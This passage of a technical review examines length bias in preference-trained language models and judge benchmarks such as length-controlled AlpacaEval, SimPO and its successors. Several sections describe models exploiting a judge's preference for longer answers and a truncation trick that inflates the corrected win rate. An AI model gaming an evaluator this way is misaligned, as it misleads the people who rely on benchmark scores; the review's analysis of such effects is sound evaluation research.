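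The labels favored longer answers only slightly, but the reward models relied heavily on length. Among eight answers to the same WebGPT prompt, reward and length had an average correlation of 0.72. Length was an easy pattern to learn, and in most of the pairs on which the reward models were confident, the preferred answer was longer. When the team balanced the Stack data so that preferred answers were not longer than rejected ones, the PPO model's answers averaged 148 tokens, shorter than the SFT model's, and beat standard PPO's 57% of the time. The same balancing on RLCD produced a model that lost to standard PPO.

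DPO has no separate reward model, but it has a similar problem. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), Park, Ermon and colleagues, a team that included three of DPO's creators, trained Pythia 2.8B on the two human-labeled datasets from the original DPO paper. In the HH dialogues, preferred answers averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7. In the TL;DR summaries, the averages were 37.9 and 35.2. The DPO models' answers were about twice as long as those in the data.

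To find out why DPO makes answers longer, Park and colleagues treated β log(π/π_ref) as DPO's implicit reward. On the dataset's own answers, it had little or no correlation with length. On answers the trained model wrote, length explained 30 to 46% of its variation. The bias therefore appeared mostly on answers unlike the training data. In the HH run they tracked, answers nearly doubled in length within the first tenth of an epoch, and the win rate peaked at that point. Length and KL divergence kept rising afterward.

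Their remedy adds α(|y_w| − |y_l|) inside the σ of the DPO loss, where |y| is an answer's length in tokens. If the preferred answer is longer, the loss starts lower and the pair has less influence on training. The change made answers much shorter without significantly affecting win rates. Among runs with similar average lengths, models trained with the added term had win rates nearly 20% higher on HH and about 15% higher on TL;DR than standard DPO models. But the standard DPO runs in this comparison had a β of 0.5, which kept them closer to the reference model, so length was not the only reason for their lower win rates.

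Other researchers have blamed the DPO loss itself. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) argues that the loss is sensitive to answer length, and presents a variant that cut output length by 10 to 40% while improving performance. SimPO's loss divides each answer's log-probability by its length.

### The correction

In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois and colleagues corrected the win rate rather than changing how models are trained. They reasoned that a model affects the judge's verdict directly, through the quality of its answers, and indirectly, through their length. They wanted to know what the win rate would be without the effect of length.

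They first fit a logistic regression to the judge's votes. For tested model m, baseline b and prompt x, the predicted chance that the judge prefers the tested answer z_m to the baseline answer z_b is

q = σ( (θ_m − θ_b) + φ · tanh( (len(z_m) − len(z_b)) / s ) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) · γ_x )

where σ is the same function as in the DPO loss. The formula has three terms:

- The model term, θ_m − θ_b, is the tested model's general advantage over the baseline.
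- The length term depends on the difference in length, divided by its standard deviation s. The tanh function flattens out for large differences, so 1,000 extra words count for little more than 500. The coefficient φ sets how much length matters for this pair of models.
- In the instruction term, γ_x measures how hard prompt x is for the baseline, and ψ_m − ψ_b sets how much that matters for the tested model. Without this term, the regression could mistake differences between prompts for effects of length.

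The second step sets the length term to zero, as if both answers had been equally long, and averages over the prompts:

LC win rate = 100 × average of σ( (θ_m − θ_b) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) · γ_x )

Suppose the instruction term is zero and a new method produces a model with a quality term of −0.4. Its answers are one standard deviation longer than the baseline's on every prompt, and φ is 0.53, so the length term is 0.53 × 0.76, or about +0.4. The quality and length terms cancel, so the raw win rate is σ(0) = 50%, and the model looks as good as the baseline. Without the length term, the LC win rate is σ(−0.4), or about 40%. An older method with the same quality term and answers as long as the baseline's would get 40% on both measures, so the new method's 10-point lead in raw win rate would come entirely from length.

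The length-controlled win rate keeps the symmetry of the raw one, so a model compared with itself still gets 50%. The maintainers estimate the prompt difficulties once, from all the models on the leaderboard, and then fit the other coefficients separately for each model. Adding a new model therefore doesn't change the other models' scores.

### How well it works

Dubois and colleagues asked several models to answer as concisely as possible or in as much detail as possible, and compared the results with those from the standard prompt.

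| Model | Concise: raw, LC | Standard: raw, LC | Detailed: raw, LC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9%, 41.9% | 50.0%, 50.0% | 64.3%, 51.6% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4%, 21.6% | 15.8%, 30.2% | 23.2%, 33.8% |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2%, 18.2% | 15.7%, 25.3% | 24.4%, 30.3% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7%, 23.0% | 18.3%, 23.7% | 24.6%, 23.2% |

Changing one sentence in the prompt shifted GPT-4 Turbo's raw win rate by 41 points and its length-controlled win rate by 10. Across models, length control reduced the standard deviation over the three prompts from about 25% of the average score to 10%. After the correction, Mixtral's score hardly varied between prompts, but Claude 2.1 still gained 5 points from a request for detail, as much as a new training method might add. Some of that gain could be a real improvement, since a request for detail can change what an answer covers as well as its length.

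Their second piece of evidence is the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, which rose from 0.94 to 0.98 on 38 models. The typical disagreement between the two rankings (the root-mean-square difference in rank) fell from about 3.8 places to 2.2. That is a real improvement if it holds up, but the bootstrap p-value is 0.07, above the usual 0.05 threshold, although the team writes in the paper's discussion that the correlation "increases significantly". They also tested two simpler corrections, which reached 0.95 and 0.96. Choosing the best of several candidates on one set of models tends to overstate the winner's advantage slightly.

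The figure spread quickly. *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models* (2024), from June of that year, cites the 0.98 correlation when introducing the benchmark. *RainbowPO* (2024) does too, though it gives the starting value as 0.93. Like AlpacaFarm's correlation, it says little about two DPO variants a few points apart. (Chatbot Arena's own rankings are also open to dispute.)

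Proprietary models, which often wrote shorter answers, mostly rose on the corrected leaderboard. The win rate of the June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose answers were just over half as long as the baseline's, went from 15.8% to 30.2%, and the model gained 20 places. Claude 3 Opus went from 29.0% to 40.4%, and Mistral Large from 21.4% to 32.7%.

The largest losses in rank were among open models that had been through preference training. The win rate of Snorkel's Mistral model, which was trained with DPO and used the best of 16 answers, fell from 34.9% to 30.0%. A Mistral model that Contextual AI had trained with KTO fell from 33.2% to 29.7%. Before the correction, both were about 10 points ahead of the leaderboard's main GPT-4 entry, which had a raw win rate of 23.6%. After it, GPT-4 had 38.1% and led both by about 8 points. Dubois and colleagues consider this consistent with open models having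 exploited the length bias, though it doesn't show whether anyone did so deliberately, since preference training would have lengthened the answers anyway.

The correction created a new way to cheat. A developer could cut most of a model's answers to a few characters and leave intact only the good ones that were about as long as the baseline's. The regression would then attribute the losses to short length and predict a high win rate at equal length. Truncating GPT-4's answers this way produced a raw win rate of 3.7% and an LC win rate of 25.9%. Penalizing large values of φ, the regression's length coefficient, reduced the LC win rate to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw figure, but had almost no effect on models whose answers had not been truncated.

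### When length is part of the quality

The LC win rate treats length as a nuisance variable and sets its term to zero. This is reasonable for padding, but it also removes credit when an answer is longer because it is better, for example because it explains a second cause of the Great Depression. *Beyond Excess and Deficiency* (2025) argues that the length people prefer depends on the question, and that earlier attempts to remove length bias made reward models less accurate because they ignored this. Dubois and colleagues list the equal-length comparison as a simplifying assumption.

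The correction also raises the win rates of models that write short answers. GPT-4 Turbo's concise answers won 22.9% of the time, and its corrected win rate of 41.9% is a prediction of how often it would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's. When nearly all of a model's answers are shorter than the baseline's, the regression has few examples near equal length, so the prediction depends heavily on the assumed shape of the length term.

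Hu and colleagues proposed matching answers by length before the judge compares them. For their benchmark, AdapAlpaca, they had GPT-4 Turbo write five baseline answers to each AlpacaEval prompt, one in each 200-word band from 0–200 to 800–1,000. The judge compares the tested answer with the baseline answer from the same band, so no regression is needed to adjust for length.

They checked this against the judgments of 25 professionals and researchers with expertise in language models. GPT-4 Turbo generated the tested answers using three prompts, one of which, "Quality Enhancement", asked for a detailed, relevant and logical answer.

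| Prompt | Raw win rate, GPT-4 judge | Raw win rate, humans | LC win rate | AdapAlpaca, GPT-4 judge | AdapAlpaca, humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 16.0% | 10.8% | 35.2% | 28.4% | 29.6% |
| Detailed | 65.8% | 61.6% | 54.1% | 57.8% | 58.9% |
| Quality Enhancement | 70.2% | 66.7% | 49.4% | 55.4% | 56.0% |

Hu and colleagues point out that the LC win rate differs from the human win rate by up to 24 points, and they conclude that correcting for length afterwards is unreliable. This comparison is unfair because the raw human win rates come from answers of unequal length, while the LC win rate estimates the result at equal length. The last column is a better comparison, because people there judged answers of similar length. The LC win rate differs from those results by about 5 to 7 points and ranks the three prompts in the same order, while the raw win rate reverses the top two.

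AdapAlpaca is still closer to the human raters, within about a point each time. But its length bands are wide, so a 40-word answer may be compared with one of 190 words. A baseline answer written to a word quota may also be worse than one the model would have written freely.

The raw human win rates differed by 51 points between the concise and detailed answers, about as much as GPT-4's did. These raters evidently wanted the extra detail, so a correction that removes the whole length effect also removes something they valued.

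### Tülu 2 retested

Hu and colleagues then used AdapAlpaca to retest the Tülu 2 models before and after DPO. The raw win rates below are from AlpacaEval 2, so they are much lower than the AlpacaEval 1 results in the Tülu 2 report.

| Model size | Average length, SFT and DPO | AlpacaEval 2 win rate, SFT and DPO | Gain | AdapAlpaca win rate, SFT and DPO | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 204, 283 | 3.6%, 8.3% | 4.7 | 5.8%, 9.0% | 3.2 |
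| 13B | 193, 277 | 4.4%, 10.8% | 6.5 | 8.1%, 13.2% | 5.1 |
| 70B | 184, 267 | 7.3%, 15.7% | 8.3 | 10.9%, 17.9% | 7.0 |

DPO made the answers about 40% longer. Matching the baseline's length reduced the gain by about a third for the 7B model and a sixth for the 70B model. Hu and colleagues concluded that DPO does produce answers that judges prefer, and that length amplifies the effect.

Measuring the gain in percentage points probably understates the role of length. Win rates near zero change by only a few points, and the shorter AdapAlpaca baselines are easier to beat, so the same improvement should add more points on AdapAlpaca. Odds are a fairer scale, and DPO multiplied the odds of winning by 2.3 to 2.7 on AlpacaEval 2 and by 1.6 to 1.8 on AdapAlpaca. On the log-odds scale that the LC regression uses, length accounts for between a third and a half of the gain.

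Neither estimate is precise. If the four win rates for each size are independent, the difference between the two gains is smaller than its standard error. The actual standard error is probably smaller, because both benchmarks use the same prompts. The difference also has the same sign at all three sizes.

### Length bias in newer judges

The 0.98 correlation is for models from early 2024, judged by GPT-4 Turbo. More recent work has mostly measured length bias in other judges and tasks. *MTalk-Bench* (2025), which covers spoken dialogue, reports a length bias of 17.3% for its language-model judges and 12.9% for its human judges. If those figures carried over to AlpacaEval, people would share about three-quarters of the length preference that the LC win rate removes.

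Comparisons can still be unfair when the answers are the same length. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) studies models that judge answers about images, and separates length bias from a bias towards answers that seem more informative. When the more informative answer was misleading in 32% of the pairs, the judges were right more than 65% of the time. When the researchers raised that share to half, accuracy fell to just above chance. If text judges behave the same way, a wrong answer that seems more informative could still beat a correct one of the same length.

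Controlling for length also does not remove a judge's preference for its own outputs. *Play Favorites* (2025) adds a separate length term for each judge to a regression that measures this self-preference. Scores rose with length, but adding these terms hardly changed the estimates of self-preference, which remained positive for the GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. An LC win rate can therefore still reflect the circularity problem in Zephyr. Preferences for formatting, such as lists, also need a separate correction.

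Not every judge favors length. *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026) examined verdicts on 600 pairs of reasoning traces and found that the longer trace won less than half the time. The LC method can handle this in principle, because it estimates φ from the judge's own votes. If a judge ignored length, φ would be close to zero and the correction would change little. Researchers have also used the regression outside AlpacaEval. *Towards Faithful and Controllable Personalization via Critique-Post-Edit Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for example, uses it to evaluate answers tailored to individual users.

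## SimPO and its successors: a standard results table

Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) introduced SimPO, a DPO variant that needs no reference model, and reported that it beat DPO by up to 6.4 points on AlpacaEval 2 and up to 7.5 on Arena-Hard. They compared nine methods in four settings on the three chat benchmarks and encouraged other researchers to adopt the same settings. Several did, and papers from 2026 still include much the same table.

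### The loss

DPO's loss rewards a model for making an answer more likely than the reference model did. But the finished model writes its answers without a reference model, so Meng and colleagues argued that training should act directly on the probabilities the model uses when it writes. Their reward is the average log-probability of an answer's tokens, multiplied by β:

L = −average of log σ( (β/|y_w|) log π(y_w|x) − (β/|y_l|) log π(y_l|x) − γ )

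The new term γ is a target margin, the amount by which the preferred answer's reward should exceed the rejected answer's. The team used β = 2 and γ = 1 for one of its Llama 3 models. With these values, if the preferred answer's tokens have an average log-probability of −0.8 and the rejected answer's −1.0, the rewards differ by 0.4. This is 0.6 short of the margin, and the loss is about 1.04. Meeting the margin requires the gap in average log-probability to grow from 0.2 to 0.5, which makes a typical token of the preferred answer about 1.65 times as probable as a typical token of the rejected one. The loss is then log 2, or about 0.69, and it keeps falling if the gap grows further.

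A little algebra shows how close this is to DPO. The expression inside DPO's σ can be rearranged as

β log π(y_w|x) − β log π(y_l|x) − [ β log π_ref(y_w|x) − β log π_ref(y_l|x) ]

The bracket depends only on the frozen reference model, so it is a fixed number for each pair. DPO therefore has a margin that varies from pair to pair. SimPO replaces this margin with a single constant and divides each log-probability by the answer's length. Most of the successors below change how the margin is set.

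The SimPO paper supports its new reward by examining training pairs that a DPO model's own reward ranked correctly. In almost half of them, the model gave the rejected answer the higher average log-probability. The DPO reward and average log-probability clearly differ, but this alone doesn't show that the difference harms the answers, because a chat model samples one token at a time and never ranks whole answers by their average log-probability.

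The ablations are better evidence. They used the two Mistral settings, which the next part describes.

| Method | Mistral-Base, LC win rate | Mistral-Instruct, LC win rate |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 15.1% | 26.8% |
| DPO with length normalization | 21.0% | 21.7% |
| SimPO | 21.5% | 32.1% |
| SimPO without the margin (γ = 0) | 16.8% | 30.9% |
| SimPO without length normalization | 11.9% | 19.1% |

Without length normalization, SimPO does worse than DPO in both settings. The margin adds almost 5 points in one setting and about 1 in the other. The second row, DPO with length normalization, matters most for the headline claim. SimPO's largest LC gain over DPO is 6.4 points, in Mistral-Base, and adding length normalization to DPO reduces that gap to half a point. (Lambert and colleagues later chose this version of DPO for Tülu 3.) In Mistral-Instruct, the same change lowers DPO's score by 5 points.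 Meng and colleagues attribute the difference to the training data, since preferred and rejected answers have similar lengths in Mistral-Instruct but not in Mistral-Base.

Dropping the reference model reduced training time by about 20% and peak memory by about 10%, although the team notes that a more careful DPO implementation could match the memory saving. Dropping it also removed the term that keeps the model near its starting point, so SimPO relies instead on a small learning rate, varied data and the model's resistance to forgetting. The team measured KL divergence from the reference model and called it reasonably small, which is more than the KTO and ORPO papers reported. But they measured it on preferred answers from a held-out set, not on answers the trained model generated, and they acknowledge that SimPO could in principle reach a low loss while its output degenerates.

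### Four settings, nine methods

The four settings combine two model families, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, with two starting points, Base and Instruct. The Base settings follow the Zephyr recipe. The Instruct settings start from chat models that Mistral and Meta had already released. For these, the team kept UltraFeedback's prompts but replaced its answers. The chat model wrote five answers to each prompt, PairRM, a small reward model, scored them, and the best and worst became the training pair. GPT-4 did not label these pairs, so the circularity problem in Zephyr is less of a concern in the Instruct settings.

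The eight competing methods are DPO, KTO, ORPO, R-DPO (the length-penalized DPO of Park and colleagues), IPO (which aims for a fixed gap between the two log ratios), CPO (a reference-free loss with an added SFT term), and two older ranking losses, RRHF and SLiC-HF. Every method used one training epoch and the same batch size.

Meng and colleagues wrote that earlier research may have underestimated the importance of tuning and so reported baselines that were too weak. They searched four learning rates for each method, along with the method's own hyperparameters, and reported the best result. This improved on comparisons like ORPO's, in which the DPO baseline had failed. After this tuning, KTO and ORPO lost to DPO on LC win rate in all four settings, and R-DPO was the only older method that beat DPO in any of them.

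SimPO had a larger hyperparameter search than DPO. With four learning rates, DPO's three values of β gave 12 combinations, while SimPO's two values of β and six of γ gave 48. If all combinations were equally good and training runs varied with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the best of 48 would beat the best of 12 by about 0.9 points on average through luck. That is too little to explain SimPO's lead, but it is a noticeable part of a 4-point gain. The choice of sampling temperature for the Llama 3 models may have helped DPO, because the team tested five values on a DPO model and used the best one for every method.

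### Where the "up to" figures come from

| Setting | LC win rate: start, DPO, SimPO | Gain over DPO | Arena-Hard: start, DPO, SimPO | Gain over DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Base | 8.4%, 15.1%, 21.5% | 6.4 | 1.3%, 10.4%, 16.6% | 6.2 |
| Mistral-Instruct | 17.1%, 26.8%, 32.1% | 5.3 | 12.6%, 16.3%, 21.0% | 4.7 |
| Llama-3-Base | 6.2%, 18.2%, 22.0% | 3.8 | 3.3%, 15.9%, 23.4% | 7.5 |
| Llama-3-Instruct | 26.0%, 40.3%, 44.7% | 4.4 | 22.3%, 32.6%, 33.8% | 1.2 |
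| Average | | 5.0 | | 4.9 |

The two headline gains come from different models, 6.4 points on AlpacaEval 2 from Mistral-Base and 7.5 points on Arena-Hard from Llama-3-Base. The typical gain is about 5 points on each benchmark. The smallest is 1.2 points on Arena-Hard, where the confidence intervals of the two models being compared overlap substantially. SimPO leads the best competitor in each setting by 3.6 to 4.8 points in LC win rate.

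These LC gains are hard to explain by chance in the choice of prompts. The paper lists standard errors of 1.0 to 1.4 points for the raw win rates. If the standard errors for the LC win rates are similar and the results are independent, each gain is between two and four standard errors. As usual, this calculation does not include variation between training runs.

Length is a bigger problem, particularly for the Arena-Hard figure. The abstract says that SimPO wins "without substantially increasing response length", but on AlpacaEval 2 its answers were longer than DPO's by 26% in Mistral-Base, 21% in Mistral-Instruct and 13% in Llama-3-Base, and slightly shorter only in Llama-3-Instruct. LC win rates correct for most of this, but Arena-Hard v0.1 has no such correction. SimPO gained 7.5 points on Arena-Hard in Llama-3-Base, where its answers to the benchmark's prompts were 25% longer. Meng and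 colleagues put the increase on Arena-Hard at around 5%, which fits Mistral-Instruct but not Llama-3-Base. When CPO beat SimPO on Arena-Hard in Mistral-Instruct, they pointed out that CPO's answers were much longer and that the benchmark might favor length, and the same caution should apply to their own 7.5-point gain.

The SimPO paper also argues that SimPO hardly exploits length, on the grounds that its LC win rate is always higher than its raw one. In Mistral-Instruct, however, the LC rate is lower, at 32.1% against 34.8%. Even where the LC rate is higher, the argument is weak, because the gap between the two rates depends on how long a model's answers are relative to GPT-4 Turbo's baseline answers. SimPO's gains over DPO are a better test of whether length helped it beat DPO. The average gain is 6.4 points in raw win rate and 5.0 in LC win rate, so the length correction removes about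 a fifth of it.

### The benchmark that found no difference

With GPT-4 as the judge, SimPO and DPO had the same MT-Bench score to one decimal in every setting (7.3, 7.6, 7.7 and 8.0). In the Llama-3-Instruct setting, SimPO raised the LC win rate from 26.0% to 44.7%, but the MT-Bench score fell from 8.1 to 8.0.

Meng and colleagues concluded that MT-Bench separates methods poorly because it has only 80 questions and scores one answer at a time. This explanation is reasonable, since LMSYS had found the same weakness when it compared MT-Bench with Arena-Hard, but it is also convenient. A benchmark may show no difference between methods because it is insensitive or because it doesn't reward the way they differ, and we can't determine which from the table. The team kept the MT-Bench column but drew its conclusions from the other two benchmarks.

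The MT-Bench column shows how much a change of judge matters. The team also had GPT-4 Turbo score MT-Bench, because it gives more accurate judgments than the original GPT-4. SimPO's scores fell by 1.0 to 1.3 points, depending on the setting. With the new judge, SimPO led DPO by 0.1 to 0.3 points in three settings and tied in the fourth. Comparing a SimPO score from one judge with a DPO score from the other would show a difference several times larger than any between the two methods.

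### Losses in mathematics

The paper's appendix reports results on six tests with answer keys. Scores on MMLU barely changed, and most methods raised scores on school science questions and TruthfulQA. Math scores on GSM8K fell.

| Setting | Start | DPO | SimPO | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Base | 28.1 | 21.8 | 22.2 | 42.2 |
| Mistral-Instruct | 40.5 | 40.3 | 35.3 | 36.9 |
| Llama-3-Base | 46.3 | 38.7 | 31.5 | 50.0 |
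| Llama-3-Instruct | 68.7 | 49.8 | 50.7 | 64.6 |

SimPO lowered the score in all four settings, by 5 to 18 points. In the Llama-3-Base setting, it scored 7 points below DPO on math but had its largest lead on Arena-Hard, whose prompts are mostly technical problems. A judge model can prefer a trained model's new answers on technical questions even when that model has become worse at problems with a known solution.

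Meng and colleagues list several possible causes of the drop in math scores, including the training data, the hyperparameters and a mismatch between the chat formats used in training and testing. They also suggest that SimPO's loss, like DPO's, can fall without making the preferred answer more likely. This is a particular danger in math, where the right and wrong answers may differ by a single token, such as the 4 in 2 + 2 = 4 and the 5 in 2 + 2 = 5. ORPO adds the ordinary SFT loss on the preferred answer, and it kept most of its math score.

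The team tested this idea by adding an SFT term to SimPO in a later version of the Llama-3-Instruct setting, which had better training labels. The GSM8K score rose from 55.7 to 64.1, but the LC win rate fell from 53.7% to 41.4%, below DPO's 48.2% on the same data.

After the team released its Llama 3 models, users complained that the models had become worse at math and general knowledge. The team then retrained the model at lower learning rates and tested it again, this time without worked examples in the prompt.

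| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | LC win rate | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference optimization | 26.0% | 78.5 | 61.7 |
| SimPO, learning rate 4 × 10⁻⁷ | 38.8% | 77.9 | 62.6 |
| SimPO, learning rate 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 44.6% | 77.0 | 62.3 |
| SimPO, learning rate 10⁻⁶ (released) | 53.7% | 57.4 | 54.9 |

Doubling the learning rate from 5 × 10⁻⁷ raised the LC win rate by 9 points and lowered the math score by 20. A researcher who tunes by chat score alone will pick the last row. On the usual version of MMLU, which puts five worked examples in the prompt, the released model had lost only 0.6 points, so even a table with an MMLU column might not have shown the damage.

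These results also complicate the comparison with DPO. At the learning rate that preserved its math score, SimPO's win rate of 44.6% is below DPO's 48.2%. That isn't a fair comparison either, because the tuned DPO model had lost 14 points on GSM8K and might also score lower on chat at a lower learning rate. A fair comparison would measure the methods' win rates at an equal loss in math, much as the original DPO paper compared methods at equal KL divergence.

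Meng and colleagues state that SimPO doesn't explicitly consider safety or honesty. They find SimPO's high TruthfulQA scores encouraging, but training on UltraFeedback's prompts makes those scores suspect, as it did for Zephyr.

### Better labels and the 72.4% model

In the later Llama 3 experiments, Meng and colleagues used a stronger reward model, ArmoRM, instead of PairRM to choose the preferred and rejected answers. DPO's LC win rate rose from 40.3% to 48.2%, and SimPO's from 44.7% to 53.7%. DPO gained 7.9 points from the new labels, more than SimPO's lead over DPO with either set of labels. With the new labels, the two methods had the same raw win rate, 47.5%, and IPO beat SimPO on Arena-Hard by 0.1 points. Meng and colleagues commented that a strong starting model and good data make the algorithms harder to tell apart.

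Their best-known result came from applying the same procedure to Gemma-2-9B-it, a chat model from Google.

| Gemma-2-9B | LC win rate | Arena-Hard | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference optimization | 51.1% | 40.8% | 87.4 |
| DPO | 67.8% | 58.9% | 88.5 |
| SimPO | 72.4% | 59.1% | 88.0 |

This time the math score did not fall, and changing the learning rate made little difference, for reasons the team could not explain. The LC win rate rose by 21 points, but DPO alone accounts for almost 17 of them and for nearly the whole gain on Arena-Hard.

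The team then submitted the SimPO model to Chatbot Arena. By September 16, 2024, it ranked 25th, compared with 36th for the original Gemma model, and first among models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. Most papers in this line of research lack votes by real users, and these votes are good evidence that the training made the model more popular. They don't show whether SimPO works better than DPO, because the team submitted only its best model. A DPO version with nearly the same Arena-Hard score might have ranked just as high.

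### The layout reused

*Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) appeared around the same time as SimPO and independently reported a similar experiment. It introduced SPPO, which repeats preference optimization for three rounds. In each round, the current model generates five answers to each of about 20,000 UltraFeedback prompts, and PairRM estimates how often each answer would beat the others. Unlike DPO's loss, SPPO's loss sets a separate target for each answer, so the probability of a winning answer should rise and that of a losing one should fall.

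Starting from Mistral-7B-Instruct, SPPO reached an LC win rate of 28.5%. The team's own three-round DPO peaked at 24.2%, but a DPO model the company Snorkel had already released scored 26.4%, so SPPO led the strongest DPO baseline by about 2 points. Starting from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, SPPO reached 38.8% and lost only 1 point on GSM8K.

Wu and colleagues chose hyperparameters using PairRM's judgments on held-out prompts, which keeps the choice separate from the benchmark scores. They also used PairRM to compare the finished models. IPO's final model beat SPPO's in that comparison, although SPPO was well ahead on AlpacaEval 2, which uses a different judge. Wu and colleagues suspect that IPO had exploited PairRM's bias toward longer answers.

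Later papers took over SimPO's models, training pairs and competitors more directly, and most of them tried to improve on its fixed margin. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaDPO*, let the margin vary from pair to pair and reported an LC win rate of 58.7%. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SPO*, changed the shape of the loss instead, so that it stops rewarding an ever-larger gap between the two answers, and claimed a 7% improvement over SimPO in LC win rate. (If SimPO's score were 40%, a gain of 7 points would bring it to 47%, but a relative gain of 7% only to about 43%.)

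Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *IRPO*, trained a second model to tell preferred answers from rejected ones and used its output to set the margin, which leaves only β and the learning rate to tune. They report gains of up to 15.4 points on AlpacaEval 2 over methods that are as easy to tune. The 15.4-point gain is in raw win rate on Mistral-Instruct, where IRPO scores 38.1% and DPO 22.7%. The corresponding LC win rates are 28.1% and 25.4%, a gain of 2.7 points. This version of IRPO has no length normalization, and they note that it produces longer answers. In three of the four settings, the better of IRPO's two versions has a lower LC win rate than SimPO, which is consistent with their more modest claim that IRPO is comparable to methods with more hyperparameters to tune.

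The strongest part of the IRPO paper is its accounting of the time spent on that tuning. One training run took 2 hours with DPO and 1.5 with SimPO, but Jang and colleagues tried three configurations for DPO and 18 for SimPO, for totals of 6 and 27 hours before any search over learning rates. The total for IRPO was 11 hours. The team also repeated the math test on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The starting model scored 78.1 on GSM8K, compared with 51.2 after DPO, 56.6 after SimPO, and 54.6 and 56.4 after the two versions of IRPO. Two years after SimPO, its successor also lowered math scores, which the IRPO paper lists as a limitation.

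*ξ-DPO* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) divides the gap between the two average log-probabilities by the size of their sum. This cancels β and keeps the gap between −1 and 1. In the example from the start of this section, the new gap would be 0.2/1.8, or about 0.11. The target for this gap, ξ, is a high percentile of the starting model's gaps on the training data, so a researcher can compute it before training. On Gemma-2-9B, the method reached an LC win rate of 75.4%, compared with 72.4% for SimPO. The paper highlights a 12% relative improvement over AlphaDPO on Mistral-Instruct. That figure is again based on raw win rates, 36.5% against 32.6%, and the lead in LC win rate is 0.9 points.

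All of these papers report length-controlled AlpacaEval 2, but their other benchmarks vary a little. Jang and colleagues dropped MT-Bench and added versions of the Arena-Hard win rate that correct for length and style. Fan and colleagues kept MT-Bench but left Arena-Hard out of their main table.

### Why the numbers cannot be chained

Gains reported in different papers can't be added together, even when the tables are similar. If SimPO beats DPO by 5 points in one paper and ξ-DPO beats SimPO by 3 in another, it doesn't follow that ξ-DPO beats DPO by 8. The scores for models that the papers share show why. All figures below are LC win rates, and "new labels" means training pairs chosen by ArmoRM.

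| Model | Meng and colleagues | Jang and colleagues | Fan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, as released | 26.0% | 22.9% | 24.0% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, as released | 17.1% | 18.0% | 19.0% |
| Mistral-Instruct with DPO | 26.8% | 25.4% | 20.3% |
| Mistral-Instruct with SimPO | 32.1% | 32.8% | 30.2% |
| Llama-3-Instruct with DPO, new labels | 48.2% | 46.6% | 51.9% |
| Llama-3-Instruct with SimPO, new labels | 53.7% | 50.7% | 55.6% |

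The first two rows involve no new training. The weights are the same public files, but the Llama model's scores differ by up to 3.1 points. The difference must come from the evaluation, perhaps from the sampling temperature, the chat format, or the version or settings of the AlpacaEval software. Scores also differ on tests with answer keys. Before any further training, the same Llama model scores 68.7 on GSM8K in the SimPO paper's main comparison and 75.9 in the SPPO paper.

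DPO on Mistral-Instruct is the clearest example. The SimPO paper reports 26.8% for it and the ξ-DPO paper 20.3%, although both teams trained on the same public set of pairs. Each score has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so the gap of 6.5 points is about 3.5 standard errors of the difference, and the sampling of prompts is unlikely to explain it. A uniformly harsher evaluation in the ξ-DPO paper wouldn't explain it either, because the model as released scored 2 points higher there. DPO improved this model by 9.7 points in the SimPO paper and by 1.3 in the ξ-DPO paper. The most likely cause is a difference in how the teams trained or tuned DPO.

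ξ-DPO's advantage therefore depends on which paper's baseline scores we use. It scores 33.2%, which is 12.9 points above DPO in its own table but only 6.4 points above DPO in the SimPO paper. Its lead over SimPO is 3.0 points in its own table and 1.1 points if we use SimPO's original score. Adding SimPO's published 5.3-point gain over DPO to ξ-DPO's 3.0-point gain over SimPO would give 8.3 points, which matches neither comparison with DPO.

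Comparing scores from different papers can reverse a ranking. With the new labels, DPO scores 51.9% in the ξ-DPO paper, higher than SimPO's 50.7% in the IRPO paper. Papers also sometimes disagree on which method is better even when each compares the two within its own table. On Llama-3-Instruct with the original PairRM labels, AlphaDPO beats SimPO by 2.8 points according to Fan and colleagues but loses by 3.3 according to Jang and colleagues.

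Copying scores between tables adds to the confusion. The ξ-DPO and SimPO papers share three settings, in which all 24 MT-Bench scores for the starting models and older methods are identical, but the LC win rates for the same models differ by up to 7 points. Fan and colleagues probably copied the MT-Bench scores from the SimPO paper, so their own model's score comes from a different evaluation run than the others in the column. Copying can also spread errors. In the SimPO paper, the main table lists an LC win rate of 12.1% for RRHF on Llama-3-Base, but the appendix lists that score for SLiC-HF and gives RRHF the score that CPO has in the main table. A researcher who copied these baselines would have to guess which table was right.

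Differences within a single table are more consistent across papers than the scores are. These three papers contain 14 comparisons of SimPO with DPO on LC win rate, and SimPO leads in all of them, by 2.0 to 9.9 points. The comparisons are not independent, because the later teams reused SimPO's training pairs. The raw win rates are less favorable to SimPO. In the three comparisons on Llama-3-Instruct with the new labels, DPO ties once and leads twice, by 0.3 and 1.2 points. In the ξ-DPO paper, DPO also leads on Gemma, by 1.9 points. With good labels, GPT-4 Turbo preferred the two methods' answers about equally often, and SimPO's lead on LC win rate came from the correction for length.

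## Tests of the benchmarks: does a higher win rate mean a better model?

Papers on DPO variants often rely on win-rate gains of a few points but claim improvements beyond a judge's preference. In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) tested whether higher scores from judge models correlate with better results on tests that need no judge. They cite four papers, including those on SimPO and ORPO, whose abstracts between them claim better instruction following, less harm, better reasoning, more accurate responses and higher-quality text.

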